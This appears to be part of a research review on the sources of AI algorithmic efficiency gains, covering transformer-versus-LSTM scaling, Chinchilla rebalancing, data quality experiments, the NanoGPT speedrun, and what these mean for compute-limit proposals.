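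### Small gains from separate changes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, examines how much of the 22,000-fold estimate can be traced to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version. They measured the compute that a transformer of 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

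| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified normalization (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute, and multiplying the gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicted that the LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute, but they measured 7.9 times as much.

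The researchers also built a "retro" transformer with the older activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from each change predicted a 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. One reason may be that an old part can do more harm in a modern design than it did in its original setting, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates the value of each modern replacement.

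The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, the combined gain was about 95% of the product of the separate gains. Gains from different improvements can clearly overlap, but how much they overlap is uncertain.

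A loss of 5.3 is also very high, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of 1 in 200. Under the 2020 law, the largest GPT-2 would reach about 1 in 10. These ablations therefore describe the early stages of learning to predict text.

### The growing gap between LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues next trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

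| Design | Total parameters | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | similar | 0.089 |
| LSTM, one layer | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 |

To reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4 nats, it needed 29 times as much. By the published fit, the transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as the higher one. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the efficiency gain should grow as the transformer's compute to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or 0.39. That predicts an increase of $27^{0.39}$, or about 3.6-fold, close to the actual 3.7-fold increase from 7.9 to 29. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fits imply that the LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute.

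The two transformers have nearly equal exponents, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the post-2017 changes as a shift in offset. SGD and AdamW also produced nearly parallel curves, although SGD was less stable. But if the small difference between the transformers' exponents (0.089 and 0.093) is real, the modern recipe's advantage would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute.

### Rebalancing parameters and data

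A gain can also grow with scale without any change of architecture. Kaplan and colleagues divided compute between parameters and training text differently from how Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended in the Chinchilla paper. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla loss law was correct and calculated how much compute a team would waste by following the 2020 formulas. The figures below follow from their equations.

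| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 advice | Chinchilla law | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 9 million parameters, 1.8 billion tokens | 29 million, 0.6 billion | 1.5 |
| $10^{19}$ | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 373 billion | 3.7 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18 |

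The 2020 recipe and the better-balanced one agree near $10^{19}$ FLOP. Above that, the 2020 recipe makes models far too large for the amount of text they are trained on. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, its loss is only about 0.1 nats higher (2.22 against 2.12), but the better-balanced recipe reaches a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

Developers did not follow the 2020 formulas closely. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The formulas recommend roughly 500 billion parameters for that much compute, but OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many historical models used, so the gain they calculated may be larger than the field's actual gain.

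### The extrapolated total of 3,360

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute budget in 2023. They also included a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts, taken from other studies.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
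| From LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All combined | 3,360 | 100% |

The factors multiply to give the total, apart from rounding, so it is natural to measure their shares in logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of about 20 times.

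The estimate of the total efficiency gain starts from the transformer's compute budget. Based on the rounded fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A retro transformer could match an LSTM trained with that same budget using about 230 times less compute, so the estimate would be several times smaller if it started from the LSTM's budget.

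Earlier versions of the paper had higher totals. One version, summarized by MIT FutureTech, the lab where the team works, had a total of 21,400 at a 2025 budget of $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and attributed 91% of the gains to the same two changes. Part of the drop to 3,360 comes from using a smaller budget, since the current fits would give about 8,000 to 9,000 at the larger one. The rest comes from changes in the estimates.

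The transformer's share is also much larger than the sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for it. Their law used the same exponents for every design, so it could not represent an advantage that grows with scale.

### Progress relative to what?

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing after 2023 and simply trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year, the efficiency of these models would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. It would not improve compared with ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the gain over them would stay at a factor of 2.

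The 63% comes entirely from growth in compute. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. The fitted exponents imply raising 4.1 to a power between 0.33 and 0.39, which gives 1.6 to 1.7. A forecaster who measured progress against LSTMs could therefore correctly predict years of rapid gains even if no developer improved on the current method.

This affects how to interpret a historical rate such as the one Ho and colleagues estimated. If the transformer's advantage grew with compute, their fit could have counted some of that growth as later inventions. The transformer was still an algorithmic advance, but its benefits would have arrived as spending on compute rose, not when it was invented.

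### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The experiments used very little compute. By the usual formula, the largest transformer run used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and the largest LSTM run about $10^{17}$. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than that transformer run. The LSTM's fitted curve reaches the 4.4-nat target at roughly $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so even the 29-fold gap probably relies on extending that curve beyond the LSTM's training runs.

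The LSTM may also be a poor guide to what large LSTMs could do. The biggest has one layer of width 384, with about 1.2 million parameters, and a vocabulary table with 19.3 million. Most of its compute goes into comparing the final vector with the vocabulary, and very little into processing the text. Gundlach and colleagues chose one layer because two did worse at every size they tried, but this doesn't show how many layers would be best with a thousand times more compute. In training, error signals could travel back only 32 tokens, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer patterns. But passages of 128 tokens hide much of the LSTM's usual weakness on long contexts, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

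Small errors in the exponents have large effects when the results are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead held the fitted coefficient fixed, which also changed the losses inside the experimental range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more sensible because it stays consistent with the measured loss, but its ends differ by a factor of 74. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

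The published confidence intervals for the exponents are no wider than ±0.001, but they cover only the fit to these runs. Tuning is a bigger concern. The transformer's exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but there is little published work to check the LSTM's against. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap, and nobody has searched as hard for the best way to scale an LSTM.

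The gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that estimates 20 at $10^{20}$. Both found that the gain grows with compute. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. The two estimates differ widely, so they add uncertainty more than they support any particular figure.

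In speech and text experiments, different teams found that transformers had a larger compute exponent than LSTMs. The transformer's advantage over an ordinary LSTM therefore probably grows with scale, but any specific multiple for the size of that advantage in 2023 is little more than an educated guess.

### Compute limits and research limits

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what this would mean for attempts to slow AI development. It uses the earlier estimates of the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, which were 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute and 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. At these rates, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 7 months and every 13 months, respectively. The current fits give a gain of about 160-fold at $10^{18}$ FLOP, which hardly changes the 13-month figure.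 But almost all of that gain comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers, so 13 months is a poor estimate of how fast progress would continue after that switch.

One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms. It assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Forethought argues that progress at constant compute is probably slower, so a limit on compute would remain effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

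Sanderson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that because some improvements help even small models, restricting hardware cannot stop progress and governments also need to monitor algorithmic research. But their best combined gain was only a factor of 3.5, and a country would get it only once. The transformer is a stronger reason for caution, because its extrapolated advantage was already a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. A limit on compute would not prevent another discovery of that size if one exists below the limit, and past scaling curves cannot rule that out.

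Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would let the largest training runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects this to be difficult, because improvements that grow with scale become easier to notice as compute budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer, a clumsy version built in 2026 might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it. But someone would still have to try the idea in a large run, and governments can monitor a few large runs more easily than thousands of small ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that some inventions may look modest, or even harmful, in small tests, so a shortage of compute could delay their discovery as well as their benefits.

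Forethought is less certain about a future in which AI systems improve their own algorithms while total compute stays fixed. Such improvement might be slow if past progress depended on growing compute. But the methods that become useful at $10^{32}$ FLOP could be more numerous or more powerful than those available now, so past rates could either overstate or understate future progress.

All of these figures concern pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning after pretraining probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. It found no conclusive evidence for this, and nobody has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

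## Data or model design as the source of the gains

Most estimates label as algorithmic any AI progress that larger models and more text do not explain, and this includes gains from better text. If a 2023 model beats a 2019 model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, its developers may have found a better optimizer, or they may only have filtered spam out of the training data. A 2026 review from Epoch AI therefore uses the term "software progress", which includes better data.

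### Tokens of unequal value

The 2020 experiments could not show how much the choice of training text matters, because Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one corpus, WebText2. They tested the trained models on other text but did not compare training corpora. The $D$ in their laws counts every token equally.

A small change to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows what such a count leaves out. Suppose each token of a better corpus is worth $q$ tokens of the old one:

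$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}}.$$

Compute is about $6ND$, so if $D' = qD$, a budget of $C$ spent on the new corpus gives $6ND' = qC$. The best loss is then what the old corpus would give with $q$ times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain from better text is $q$. A historical fit with no term for $q$ will include this gain in the effect of publication year, along with every other improvement.

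How much of the gain from better training data shows up in an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the test used. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better data only slightly improves the loss on a fixed set of text. If so, the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which relies on such losses, includes little of that gain. Benchmark scores are more sensitive to data, because developers can train on text that resembles the questions.

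Anson Ho, who led that study and wrote the Epoch review, now thinks that data may explain most of the measured progress. His 2024 fit could not reliably separate better use of data from better use of parameters. Even a reliable separation would be ambiguous, because an optimizer that increases learning from each token has the same effect on the fit as higher-quality data.

### Similar designs, different text

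An AI researcher who writes as Beren made the case for data in August 2025. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Beren also points to spending on data. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

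He admits he offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's corpus is also bigger than Llama 2's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. He uses "high quality" to mean data close to the tasks people care about or, more cynically, to the tests. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

Ho finds the argument attractive because the gains seem too large for model design to explain. His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A tenfold rate would compound to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs do not differ nearly enough to explain that. Training on a larger model's outputs could account for some of the gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the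 larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than 30-fold if one ignores the compute that went into the larger model. But some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find rapid progress, so Ho is not convinced that such training is enough to explain the gains.

Beren suggested training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time, to see where the improvement comes from. He would bet that it comes from the datasets.

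### Crossing recipes with corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 has almost exactly this design. The experimenters took one public model recipe (architecture, optimizer, initialization and training settings) for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also took seven public corpora. The oldest, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens and is an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a far larger web collection filtered with a trained classifier.

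The five compute budgets ran from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size. At each budget the experimenters tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest held-out loss. They could not use loss to compare models trained on different corpora, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. To calculate a gain, they took a score that the older recipe or corpus had reached and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it.

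At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The experimenters report 3.24 times as much gain from data, which is the first multiplier divided by the second. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

But the gains overlap. Changing both recipe and corpus gave a measured improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, the contribution of each change depends on which is made first. Changing the data first gives a 12.0-fold gain and leaves only 1.25-fold for the recipe, while changing the recipe first gives 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for the data. Data's share of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale is therefore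 between 52% and 92%.

The experimenters nevertheless call the two effects mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Both findings can be true, because the effects on scores can add without the compute gains multiplying. Gaining a point on the benchmark may take a different proportional increase in compute at different scores. Each combination had only one training run.

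Two odd results show how much the measured gains depend on the test. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on held-out educational web text. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and court opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Both results are fairly uncertain because their multipliers rely on extrapolation, but a corpus of patents may well be poor preparation for everyday multiple-choice questions and good preparation for other tasks. The experimenters also searched only a limited range of learning rates, and they expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to exceed their error bars.

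The figure of 3.7 leaves out the two largest design improvements, to which Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the total gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers came before the starting point, since GPT-2 was already a transformer. The experimenters also chose the best model size for every recipe, so even the 2019 model had the balance between parameters and text that developers learned to use only in 2022.

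Little of the figure for data, on the other hand, comes from having more text. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP trains a model of 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough text for that. A run of a little over $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP would use all of it. Past that point, a larger corpus would have an advantage even if its text were no better.

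### What a small run cannot register

The experimenters warn against concluding that most progress before 2025 was data engineering and that model research hardly mattered. In their view, model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and processors wait for each other. Better-placed normalization, mixture-of-experts layers and FlashAttention help with these problems, which are rare in a model of 300 million parameters. A compute-equivalent gain cannot measure this kind of progress, because if the old method fails at a given scale, no amount of extra compute will make it match the new one.

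They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for bad text. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality.

Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, draws a different conclusion from other evidence, calling data a prime example of an improvement that depends on scale. In training curves published with FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, he sees a large early gain from better data, then a roughly constant saving, then a growing gain again. The crossed experiment can't settle whether the gain from data depends on scale, because its largest budget was about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's.

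In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter raised a comparison at larger scale. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter thought this gain came without synthetic data or distillation, and took it as evidence for better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either difference could explain the result, since nobody has trained Gopher's design on the other corpus.

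### A 600-fold fall in cost

Byrnes offers a breakdown of a single well-documented case. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, announced that his small training codebase, nanochat, could beat GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations, for about $73. Willison (2026) reproduces the announcement, which puts the original cost in 2019 at around $43,000. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving as follows:

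- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from the core learning algorithm, such as architecture and optimizer
- 2.5 from making better use of a given machine
- 8 from better data

He presents these as plausible numbers that multiply to the right total, and says he did not check them in detail. By his numbers, data accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale when hardware is excluded. That is a smaller share than in the crossed experiment, if its result is taken at face value.

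He estimates more broadly that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure excludes methods for long contexts, which he considers probably very important but cannot quantify. It also excludes tuning code to hardware, which can save a lot of compute, but only until the processor is fully busy. Finally, it excludes training models to follow instructions or to reason at length, because he thinks an efficiency multiplier doesn't describe the resulting change in abilities well. One reader objected to this last exclusion, arguing that if such training lets a small model match a larger one, it has saved compute like any other improvement.

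### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun keeps the training corpus fixed, which takes data out of the comparison. Since May 2024, contestants have raced to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from the FineWeb corpus. They all train on FineWeb with eight H100 processors, but may change the architecture, optimizer, schedule and code.

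The NanoGPT speedrun started from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stalled until July, and then cut 20% off that time by autumn. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that reached 81.2 seconds in May 2026. The lowest time on record in mid-2026 was 77.5 seconds, about 35 times faster than Karpathy's run. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* credits the record to an automated research system from the company Recursive, and gives the best human time as 79.7 seconds.

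Most of this progress came from modest ideas. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records and found that changes of shallow or moderate depth, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, produced 21-fold of a 31-fold speedup. A few changes were deeper, such as the Muon optimizer, which began in the speedrun and which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. In a later report, METR (2026) found that contestants cut the time by 57%, a factor of 2.3, after January 2025 with many small improvements, none larger than 8%.

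A shorter time can come from better code that gets more operations per second out of the same processors, without any reduction in computation. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that FLOP fell almost as fast as the time. Speedups that did not reduce FLOP came to only about 1.1-fold over the whole contest. This looks low, given that one upgrade of the PyTorch library brought a 9% speedup. Other changes may have used the hardware less efficiently and cancelled part of such gains. The starting code was also already fast in 2024.

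Estimates of the savings in running time differ much more for the longer period since 2019. Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707-fold, while Gundlach puts the cost reduction at about 75-fold. METR notes that both think FLOP efficiency rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing the totals by that leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for faster execution on Whitfill's figures and only 2 to 3 on Gundlach's. They therefore disagree about how inefficiently the 2019 code used its hardware.

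A separate track of the contest isolates the optimizer by counting training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 runs on this track. The better agent cut the steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

### Why the estimates differ

With the data fixed, the speedrun reduced FLOP by a factor of nearly 30 in two years, while published recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 in six. Contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, whereas a published model's recipe has to work for much larger and longer runs. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. But Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains when the speedrun's methods were applied at 1.5 billion parameters. The factor of 3.7 is therefore better read as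 the gain from the recipes developers published than as a limit on what model design can do.

| Comparison | Gain from data | Gain from model design |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes crossed with corpora, 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| Byrnes, GPT-2 to nanochat | 8 | 5 |
| Gundlach, GPT-2-sized models | 2 to 4 | about 30 |

Gundlach's low figure for data comes partly from a narrower definition. Karpathy matched the HellaSwag score of the smallest GPT-2 with under 10 billion tokens of filtered educational text, which suggests a roughly tenfold gain over the original training. But OpenAI had probably gone through its small corpus many times and had not balanced model size against the amount of text. Gundlach counts those as mistakes in using data, and attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 to the quality of the text itself. He finds large data gains more plausible on specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath,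 a set of very hard mathematics problems. He and Beren roughly agree on that point, because Beren's examples are mostly of developers preparing models for particular tasks.

### What a large share for data would mean

If better text supplied most of the gains after 2019, that would support part of the broad conclusion people drew from the 2020 paper. A developer who kept GPT-2's architecture and optimizer but trained on a 2025 corpus would have got most of the joint improvement in the crossed experiment. Model details would then matter less than historical estimates of "algorithmic" progress suggest.

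It would also contradict the simpler belief that only quantity matters. Two teams could train models with the same parameters, tokens and compute, and one could need twelve times as much compute to match the other's scores. The three variables in the 2020 laws would not explain the difference. Those laws predict loss well along a series of models trained on one kind of text, but they don't specify how much of another kind would be equally useful.

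Ideas could still be important even if better data accounted for a large share of the gains. Filtering the web with a classifier is a method someone had to devise, and synthetic text is produced by an algorithm. Readers of Byrnes's post disagreed about whether to count such work as data or as algorithms, and reclassifying it would change the shares without changing any measurement. Amodei's version of the scaling hypothesis avoids this problem because it already includes the quality and breadth of the data among the things that matter. The importance of data quality refutes only a version that leaves them out.
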